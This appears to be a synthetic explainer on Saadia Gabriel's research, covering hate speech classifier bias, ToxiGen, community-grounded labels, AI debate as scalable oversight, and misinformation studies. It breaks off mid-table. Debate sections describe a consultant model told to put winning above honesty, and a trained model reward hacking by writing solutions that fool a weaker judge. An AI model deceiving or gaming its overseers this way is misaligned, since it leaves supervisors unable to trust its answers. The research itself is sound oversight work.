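# Saadia Gabriel on AI debate, misinformation and the safety of language models

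## Who is Saadia Gabriel, and how did work on hate speech shape her view of AI safety?

Saadia Gabriel is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she runs the Misinformation, AI and Responsible Society (MARS) Lab. Her field is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most of her research is about how text misleads or harms people, and whether software can recognise that harm without causing harm itself.

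Gabriel received her doctorate from the University of Washington in 2023, according to *Saadia Gabriel*, her UCLA Samueli faculty page. Her advisers, according to her website, were Yejin Choi, who works on commonsense reasoning in language models, and Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher. As a student she interned at Microsoft Research and at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle whose researchers co-wrote several of her early papers. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT and a faculty fellowship at New York University (NYU), and moved to UCLA in July 2024. *CDS Celebrates Saadia Gabriel, Forbes 30 Under 30 Honoree*, a profile from NYU CDS's press office, links her time with NYU's Alignment Research Group and Center for Responsible AI to two newer interests, mental-health applications and debate as a way to oversee AI. Her work may also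 have a personal root. In the episode notes to *From Hate Speech to Best Paper* (2026), an interview on the podcast Women in AI Research, the hosts say, in their words and not hers, that she has experienced targeted hate speech herself.

Some terms recur in her work and in the arguments around it:

- A language model (LLM) is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, such as GPT-4.
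- An annotator is a person whom researchers pay or recruit to label text, for example as offensive or harmless.
- A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as toxic and not toxic.
- Scalable oversight means methods by which people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do.
- Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge, who decides which is right.
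- Consultancy is the comparison protocol: one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.
- The judge is the person or model that gives the final answer after a debate or consultancy.
- A persona is a description of someone's background and beliefs that researchers give to a model so that it answers as that person might.
- Calibration is how well someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right.
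- Community-grounded is Gabriel's term for AI that developers build and test with the judgements of the people it affects.

### Scale against safety

Gabriel summarizes her general position in the abstracts of two talks from 2026. One is *Human in the machine*, given at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI), and the other is an April talk at the University of Southern California, announced in USC CAIS's *Saadia Gabriel Seminar*. She opens both by observing that language models already help decide what people see on social media and serve as mental-health support tools, so their failures affect people who never chose to rely on them. She describes a "growing disconnect between scalability and safety in LLMs" and calls for a community-grounded approach to close the gap between AI systems and their users.

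The two talks support the thesis with partly different studies, which suggests that the thesis came first and that she sees quite varied work as evidence for it. Both began with research on how AI agents can change the beliefs of cognitively biased users. In Toronto she then discussed the limits of using AI agents in place of human evaluators, and ways to align systems with individual and community perspectives. At USC she discussed how models learn to reason from weak supervision, and mental-health chatbots that respect both clinical guidance and patients' views.

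The abstracts don't define the disconnect, but Gabriel's *Research Statement*, from about 2022, comes close to explaining it. Borrowing an idea from Zeerak Waseem, Joachim Bingel and Isabelle Augenstein, she calls datasets "disembodied" when their makers remove context in an attempt to make them universal. To collect a hundred thousand posts, researchers discard information about who was speaking, to whom, and in what kind of forum, which often determines whether a remark was an insult or a greeting. She also complains that neither researchers nor companies had thoroughly tested their toxicity models against real-world use and the diverse perspectives of users. In the abstracts and the research statement, she does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate AI.

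Both complaints come out of work on hate speech. (Her lab also studies how attackers get past chatbot safeguards, and how to defend against them.)

### A dialect that classifiers took for abuse

Perspective, a public toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, once gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of African American English understand the two as equally harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which Gabriel co-wrote with four others, traced this kind of error to the labels in the training data.

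The team examined two collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets, one of 24,783 and one of 99,996, that were widely used to train hate speech classifiers. A separate word-based model estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It had almost no correlation with the stricter label "hate speech" in the smaller collection (r = −0.06). The problem was mainly with the looser category, which left annotators more room to apply their own sense of what is rude.

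Next the team trained a classifier on each collection and counted false positives, meaning harmless tweets that the classifier flagged as offensive. The classifier from the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English, against 9.0% of those in what the paper calls White-aligned English. Checking only overall accuracy would have missed this problem, because accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%.

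The same pattern appeared in other data. On a corpus of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. On tweets from survey participants who had reported their race, the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if its author was African American. These comparisons assume, as the authors acknowledge, that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects.

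The team tested whether better instructions could fix the labels. Workers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of ratings that marked a tweet as potentially offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect information and to 30.1% with the racial prompt. Only the racial prompt made a statistically significant difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

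This is good evidence that missing context inflates the labels, but weaker evidence that the new labels are right, because the experiment did not check them against the judgement of people who speak the dialect. Three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered as they did to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Another team, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets of tweets, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Davidson and Weber had helped build the smaller of the two datasets that Gabriel's team examined. In her research statement, Gabriel describes this bias as discrimination against at-risk people by "the very algorithms developed for their protection".

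### What a post implies

A label of "toxic" or "not toxic" doesn't explain the judgment to a moderator, and a classifier can assign it based on dialect alone. Gabriel told NYU CDS that she and her Washington labmates wanted a framework that took in "more than just what's shown explicitly in the text". Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built one in *Social Bias Frames*, which replaces the single label with seven questions, some with fixed answers and some with free-text answers.

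In one post from their data, the writer grumbles about Korean artists because their names are hard to pronounce. The annotator judges that the post could offend someone, but that it isn't lewd and the writer didn't mean to offend. Because the post might offend, the annotator then records whether it concerns a group or only an individual, in this case a group, "Korean folks". The annotator writes out the implied stereotype, that they "have weird names", and finally records that the writer doesn't seem to belong to the group. The post contains no slur and, on this reading, no malice, so it would pass both a keyword filter and a filter that looked for intent.

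The team collected such annotations for 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with three annotators per post. They trained versions of GPT and GPT-2, early OpenAI language models, to fill in the frame. The better model reached an F1 score of about 79 out of 100 on offensiveness (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are flagged correctly with the share of relevant posts that get flagged). It scored about 70 on whether a post concerned a group. It was weakest on stereotypes, where it did well mostly when the stereotype reused words from the post. Given a sarcastic post about an election won by Hamas, it produced the stock claim that Muslims are terrorists, while the human annotators had written about authoritarian government.

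The data also had two problems. About 82% of the annotators were White, so the frame's account of what a group supposedly suffers came largely from people outside that group. Over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in the corpus were in toxic posts, so a classifier trained on it can do well by treating any mention of Jewish people as a sign of toxicity.

### Why the team had a machine write hate

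*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites that 93% figure as a reason to stop relying on posts from the web. Researchers usually find hateful posts by searching for keywords, which turns up many slurs but few insinuations, and hardly any ordinary, friendly sentences about the groups concerned. So the team used GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half meant as toxic and half as benign. About 98% contain no profanity or slur.

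For each group, the researchers gathered 20 to 50 benign example sentences from blogs and news, and as many toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They prompted GPT-3 with a handful, added the best of its continuations to the pool and repeated. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier during generation. At each step, the system scored possible next words by a weighted sum of two log-probabilities, one from the language model, to keep the text fluent, and one from the classifier. After a toxic prompt, the search favoured words that made the classifier rate the text as benign, and after a benign prompt it favoured words that made the classifier rate it as toxic. This produced statements that the classifier was likely to misjudge.

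Human annotators found the text realistic but often disagreed with the labels on statements meant to be toxic. On a sample of 792 statements, a majority of annotators judged 90.5% to be written by a person. In a smaller comparison, annotators agreed with the intended label for 95.2% of the ordinary benign statements, 67.7% of the ordinary toxic ones, and 40.3% of the toxic ones that the classifier had helped to steer. Since the team used the intended labels for training, a good part of the "toxic" half is mislabeled.

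Training on ToxiGen still improved HateBERT, a hate speech classifier of the time, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic statement above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equal to a coin flip. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on the Social Bias Frames test posts and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate, both written by people. On ToxiGen's own test statements, it rose from 0.57 to 0.96. The larger gain on ToxiGen suggests that the classifier learned something about implicit hate, but rather more about how GPT-3 writes it. NYU CDS reports that Meta and Microsoft later used the resulting detection model in production.

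In a short comment on policy, Gabriel and her co-authors also say they want such tools to be used alongside human experts and well-informed regulation, because moderation errors can disproportionately affect minorities.

### How newer systems do

GPT-2, GPT-3 and HateBERT are now outdated, and their scores are a poor guide to present systems, but the problem remains. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, frequently misread hate expressed through metaphor. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, still treat ToxiGen as a challenging test. They beat standard prompting on it by having a moderator model consult other models that stand in for particular communities. This is a low-cost version of community grounding, and it raises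 the question of how well, if at all, AI agents can replace human evaluators, which is Gabriel's Toronto topic.

The broadest recent test is by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ran five open moderation systems, including two current guard models, which screen text for harm, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful statements from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Two of the authors work for Tuteliq, a safety vendor, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools fail. These tests used open or older systems, so they don't settle how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

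Sabadin and colleagues also complicate the lesson of the 2019 study. If researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a system that flags nothing has no false positives. Lowering a classifier's sensitivity to avoid wrongly flagging a dialect also leaves its speakers less protected from real abuse, so any fix has to account for both false positives and missed abuse.

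### Asking the people a post is about

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), with Gabriel as last author, asked members of eight targeted groups to rate posts for toxicity: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They took 2,520 posts from ToxiGen and had GPT-4o write surrounding comments, which gave another 4,302 versions with a conversation attached. Each of the 6,822 items got six ratings of how toxic it would be to the targeted group, three from members (the "ingroup") and three from outsiders (the "outgroup"). All 828 annotators lived in the United States.

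Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Mostly, outsiders saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people. For posts about Asians the pattern was reversed, with outsiders missing harm that members recognised. So no single correction, such as "be less sensitive", would make outsiders agree with members.

Existing tools did poorly when the members' labels served as the right answers:

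| System | Accuracy, all test posts (%) | Accuracy, posts with conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6 | 57.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| LlamaCitizen-8B | 75.2 | 74.5 |

LlamaCitizen-8B is Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B after training on the members' labels. The 10.9-point gain is large and put the model ahead of much bigger ones, although o4-mini still did better on posts about Black people.

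Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same model on outsiders' labels, which gave 72.3%, and on a majority vote of everyone, which gave 74.9%. Outsiders' labels therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement that members' labels did. Members' labels beat the majority vote by 0.3 points, or roughly two posts in a test set of 669. Suvarna and colleagues take the result as support for members' labels. A more cautious reading is that including members helps somewhat, and that excluding everyone else adds next to nothing on this test.

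### Whose label counts

The main objection to this approach is that members of a group disagree with one another, so there may be no community view for a model to learn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured this disagreement in three datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled a given text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

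Their explanation splits each person's judgement into three parts: how a broad public sees the text, how the person's demographic profile shifts that view, and a personal remainder that demographics cannot predict. For one individual, the remainder is much larger than the shift. When judgements are averaged over n people, the variance of the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the shift stays. Consistent with this, telling prompted models about an annotator's background left their accuracy on individual labels almost unchanged (0.587 without it, 0.588 or 0.589 with it). The models' error in predicting the whole population's average judgement fell from 0.191 to 0.128 when they also reasoned about that background.

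So Wang and colleagues' view allows for a community-grounded classifier, provided that it predicts a group's average rating and that the average includes enough members. ModelCitizens uses three members per post. Any two panels of three people will disagree on some posts, so some of the 27.5% disagreement must be unrelated to group membership. But group membership must explain part of it, since the differences between members' and outsiders' ratings were statistically significant.

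The other half of the objection is that somebody has to decide whose average counts, and numbers cannot settle that. In ModelCitizens, the researchers decided by picking the eight groups, partly by who was available on the recruitment site, and making members' ratings the standard of correctness. The ToxiGen team had openly given a moral reason for a choice like this, which was that they wanted to shift power towards the targets of oppression. The accuracy figures are unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't share that aim.

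Suvarna and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of limitations. They write that an aggregate score for any group fails to capture the range of views within it and overlooks people who belong to several groups. They propose that community partners, social scientists, moderation practitioners and policymakers also take part in the decisions, but they don't offer a rule for resolving disagreements among them.

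## Can a debate between two AI systems help people judge claims they already have strong views on?

The people who rated posts for ModelCitizens knew how remarks come across to the groups they target, which the researchers couldn't look up. A person supervising a capable AI system may instead know less than the system, and may also firmly believe something false.

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, the training rewards both. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate each other and rewarding whichever one convinced the judge. A debater can gain by exposing a flaw that the judge would have missed, and the judge only has to follow the argument, not solve the original problem. The proposal rests on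 the hope that a lie is harder to defend under attack than the truth.

Many of the early tests used reading comprehension. The debaters had a passage of text and the judge, who didn't, had to answer a question about it. Akbir Khan and colleagues used this set-up in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy, where there is only one adviser, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. Few people have strong feelings about what happens in an unfamiliar story, so these tests left open whether debate also works on judges who have already made up their minds.

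### People with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), with Gabriel as last author, tested this question in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptics, believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalised patients, and another was that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness.

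Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one in each round. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct in about half the sessions. Afterwards the judge gave a final verdict, a new confidence rating and a written explanation. A session took about 11 minutes, and the team collected 448 usable sessions for each protocol.

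The advisers could cite web pages that the team had gathered, including some from misinformation sites that backed the false version of a claim. Judges couldn't read the pages, so they depended on the advisers' account of them. The team told the consultant in its prompt that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

| Judges | Protocol | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Change (points) |
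|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 | −1.4 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 | −7.5 |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 | +7.0 |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 | +5.0 |

The study's headline figure, a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges, is the gap between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by only 6.9 points from its starting level, and most of the remaining gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate.

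Skeptics gained just as much from debate. Debate beat consultancy by only 4.7 points among them because consultancy helped them too, and that difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). The team also tested whether debate's advantage depended on a judge's prior beliefs and found no significant effect (p = 0.13). So the claim that mainstream judges benefit most is tentative.

Debate did best at protecting answers that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions under both protocols. Judges who started out very sure of a right answer abandoned it 13.1% of the time after a debate and 26.7% of the time after a consultancy. Skeptics changed their answers in similar patterns under both protocols. The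 study is fairly good evidence that a second adviser can stop the first from talking people out of the truth, but it doesn't show that debate corrects more mistakes than a single adviser would.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. With debate, the average score fell from 0.272 to 0.231, from slightly worse than always reporting 50% to slightly better. With consultancy, it rose from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

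The comparison is flawed, though, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before the advice was similar in both sets of sessions, which suggests that the chosen judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, which could explain some of debate's 10-point advantage.

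In the June 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, only models judged claims about climate change. According to the abstract of the later NeurIPS 2025 version, people judged climate claims too, and debate's advantage was 4 to 10% across COVID-19 and climate. The advantage was 10% for COVID-19, so it was presumably nearer 4% for climate.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

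An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is an odd baseline for judging debate, since most real assistants are right more often. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give.

The COVID-19 results make it possible to check how much this matters. When the consultant argued for the correct answer, judges who already agreed with it ended up right in 89.6% of 135 sessions, and judges who started out wrong ended up right in 74.7% of 83. Overall, judges ended up right in about 183 of these 218 sessions, or 84%.

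When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who already believed that answer ended up right in 18.9% of 90 sessions, and judges who had started out right stayed right in 49.3% of 140. Overall, judges ended up right in about 86 of these 230 sessions, or 37%.

Judges were about 14 points more accurate with a truthful consultant than with debate, and about 33 points less accurate with a false one. If judges kept reacting the same way, a consultant who told the truth about 70% of the time would match debate, and one who told the truth 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79% accuracy.

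The reply is that oversight exists for cases in which nobody knows how often the adviser is right. If developers could tell honest advice from dishonest advice, they could reward the honest kind. The half-and-half consultant represents a bad case, in which people giving feedback can't tell the two apart and training rewards them equally. The 37% is therefore the number to worry about, and debate guards against it. That seems right to me as a defence of the baseline, but it means that debate lowers accuracy whenever the adviser would have been honest anyway.

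Judges were 6.9 points more accurate after debate than before it, a comparison that doesn't depend on consultancy. But the study had no group of judges who spent the same 11 minutes reading the sources or a neutral summary of both sides, and such a group might have improved as much.

### Models in the judge's seat

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o do the judging. Some of these judges had personas, which combined a real participant's age, education, politics and other traits with that person's beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, persona judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people (70.1%). The team sees this as a sign that persona judges could help supervise frontier models.

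The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. GPT-4o judged copies of itself, so no weaker system was supervising a stronger one. It may also have known many of the answers already, because the claims and the evidence on them had been public for some time before its release. In an appendix, the team notes that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B "sometimes even improves" on its unaided answers after a debate, which suggests that its answers often didn't improve.

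The personas also did little to make the model judge like the people it was imitating. In debates, persona judges gave the same verdict as the human judge 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would still agree on about 61% of true-or-false verdicts. It is unclear why the personas raised accuracy, since half of them came from skeptics. These agreement rates are one example of the limits Gabriel discussed in Toronto.

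### A second test with human judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a similar study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and a range of models as judges. Each person judged only one debate, which removes the practice effect. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

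Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This supports the COVID-19 result, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started below chance, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too small to show clearly that 57.6% is better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

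The results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Both answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges did. This can't fully explain the difference, because Carro and colleagues also gave models false starting beliefs, and in most of their settings debate still produced no gain comparable to the human one.

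They also had panels of judges deliberate. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. This is evidence against automating oversight by adding more copies of the same judge.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues gave a more specific account in May 2026 of when debate helps an AI judge. In their debates, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic chooses whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the matching consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This comparison avoids the objection to the COVID-19 baseline because no model has to argue for an answer it rejects.

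Under the main prompts, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) in three of five pairings of models, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Debate helped mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough.

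The test covered only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues warn that it doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that GPT-4o is much use as a judge of GPT-4o. It also points to a problem for the human judges in the COVID-19 study, who couldn't open the sources and so had few ways to check anything.

Debate can do harm when neither side is right. Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose and defend a solution. In one test with GPT-5, when both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time under consultancy. The judge tended to conclude that one of the two confident opponents must be right. When a claim is either true or false, one side must be right, but many public controversies don't have one correct side.

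### Training with debate

All of these experiments use debate to help a judge reach a verdict. The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, which also gives the models thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate training on mathematics problems.

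The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash using verdicts from a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the reward. In the baseline, this judge saw only the proposed solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. If a fraction r of the judge's votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

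In the baseline, the model soon learned to write solutions that fooled the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The 2-point improvement in the peak is small. The stability is more useful, because without true answers developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

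However, debate needed word limits to work. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but cut off some explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

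### Learning from unreliable rewards

Even with a good protocol, supervisors will still reward some wrong answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues, including Gabriel, studied when a model can learn despite these errors. Gabriel also discussed this subject in her USC talk.

The team trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, normally with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They weakened this supervision in three separate ways. They used as few as eight training problems, corrupted the answer labels on up to 90% of the problems, or removed the labels and computed the reward from the model's own outputs.

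Success depended on how soon the training reward levelled off, which the team defined as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point after 302 steps, by which time it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a separate test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

Llama and Qwen differed in what the team calls reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the intermediate steps logically support the final answer. Lack of variety doesn't explain Llama's failure, since its outputs were more diverse than Qwen's throughout. Llama often reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them, which suggests that it was memorising. Training it first on worked examples with explicit reasoning corrected this, while training on final solutions alone did not. Further pretraining on mathematical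 text strengthened the effect. After both kinds of training, a Llama model that had previously failed learned successfully in all three settings.

A quickly rising reward is therefore weak evidence that training is working. The models that learned least reached the top reward soonest, and in the DeepMind baseline the reward rose while accuracy fell. Supervisors would learn more by checking beforehand whether a model's reasoning supports its answers.

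A human judge's mistakes depend on what the model writes, and a model in training can learn to write whatever the judge tends to get wrong. The corrupted labels in this experiment didn't depend on the model's writing, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could safely learn from judges who are right 70% of the time, as people were after the COVID-19 debates.

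## How does misinformation affect readers, and can language models counter it?

The judges in the COVID-19 debates had to trust the debaters' account of the sources. Some of Gabriel's early papers deal with a simpler form of this problem, in which a language model writes a summary that reads well but misstates the document.

*Discourse Understanding and Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), which she co-wrote, describes a system that uses two models to write abstracts for scientific papers. The first, a version of GPT-2, generates several possible abstracts from a paper's introduction. The second scores each draft on one quality, such as the share of its key phrases that also appear in the introduction, or how naturally each sentence follows the one before. The system keeps the draft with the best combined score, which gives equal weight to the second model's score and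 the probability that the first model assigned to the text.

When crowdworkers compared pairs of abstracts, they judged the one chosen for factual consistency more accurate 32% of the time and the first model's own choice more accurate 28%. The rest were ties. Choosing for sentence flow improved accuracy slightly more (30% against 23%). The gains are small, and choosing among drafts can't help when all of them are wrong.

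To measure such gains without paying raters, researchers need an automatic score that falls as a summary gets less accurate. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) sets five conditions for such a score. A correct summary should score above a random one, with flawed summaries in between. The score should fall as errors accumulate, for all common types of error and in different kinds of text, and it should agree with human judgement. The team tested ten scores by adding one to three errors to correct summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, two standard measures of word overlap, failed. On short BBC news summaries, both rose slightly as the team added errors other than wrong names.

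One summary in the data reported that Scotland's renewable energy output had increased by 45%. Changing "increased" to "decreased" reverses the meaning but leaves the sentence fluent, and ROUGE-L doesn't detect the change. Other scores passed most of the tests with inserted errors, but on real machine-written news summaries, even the best of the ten scores correlated at only −0.17 with the level of error.

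### How readers react to headlines

A text's effect on readers depends on more than its accuracy, since people may share a story they doubt. Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues (2021) adapted the approach of Social Bias Frames to describe these effects in *Misinfo Reaction Frames*. A reaction frame records what readers think the writer is implying, how they would feel, what they would do, how likely they would be to read or share the story (from 1 to 5), and whether they think it is real news or misinformation. It also records the correct label.

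One false headline in the collection is "Thai police arrested a cat for disobeying the curfew order". According to the human annotation, the writer is implying that governments are "ludicrous and obtuse", readers would feel disbelief, and the story scores 1 out of 5 for spread. Two language models trained on such annotations also labelled the headline false, but GPT-2 gave the implied message as "animals can be dangerous", and T5, a Google model, gave it as "lockdowns are enforced in thailand". Neither answer includes the mockery of government, the part that might appeal to someone who already distrusts officials.

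The team collected 25,164 headlines about COVID-19, climate change and cancer, and crowdworkers supplied 69,885 distinct interpretations and reactions. After a trial round, the team removed workers who distinguished real headlines from false ones less than 70% of the time, so the responses come from fairly discerning readers. Many of the climate headlines got their "correct" label from a rating of the outlet's reliability rather than a check of the claim.

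The models learned to produce the annotators' answer from a headline with markers for its topic and the part of the frame to fill in. The team tested them on headlines from late 2020 and 2021. The larger T5 model separated real news from misinformation with an F1 score of 81 out of 100, and a classifier already trained on COVID-19 tweets reached 85, compared with 75 for the annotators. The models predicted spread poorly, with a best F1 of 31.

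The team then checked whether the predictions could help readers. Crowdworkers rated how much they trusted each of 196 headlines, half of them false. They rated each headline again after reading a machine-written sentence about what the writer was implying. With the smaller T5 model, trust tended to rise for real news and fall for misinformation (r = 0.24), although raters reported a change in only about 16% of judgements. With the larger T5 and GPT-2, changes in trust barely correlated with whether the headline was true (r = −0.03 and −0.04), and raters tended to trust all the headlines less.

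Some of the helpful changes were accidental. For example, readers became more suspicious of a misleading headline about falling infections in Wisconsin after GPT-2 wrongly connected it with Florida. A machine-written explanation can therefore change how much people trust a headline, but the evidence that it changes trust in the right direction comes from one of three models.

### Adding a verdict

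A more direct approach is to tell readers whether a headline is true and give them a reason to believe that verdict. Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MisinfoEval* with a simulated news feed. The entry checks were passed by 4,950 crowdworkers in the United States. Each feed had five headlines that people could like, share or flag, and a "Find out more" button opened a pop-up labelling the headline true or false.

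One version showed only the verdict. Other versions added a stock sentence saying that an AI model, or non-partisan fact-checkers, had checked the claim. Another used a reaction frame from the earlier project, and the last had an explanation of under 100 words that GPT-4 wrote for that headline.

| Pop-up | Accuracy before → after (%) | False posts shared (%) | False posts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
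| Verdict only | 55.0 → 79.3 | 5.1 → 4.2 | 4.4 → 21.4 |
| "Checked by AI" | 51.9 → 91.0 | 9.6 → 17.0 | 2.8 → 29.0 |
| "Checked by fact-checkers" | 55.8 → 90.0 | 2.4 → 5.6 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Reaction frame | 55.1 → 95.8 | 4.6 → 0.0 | 3.8 → 1.0 |
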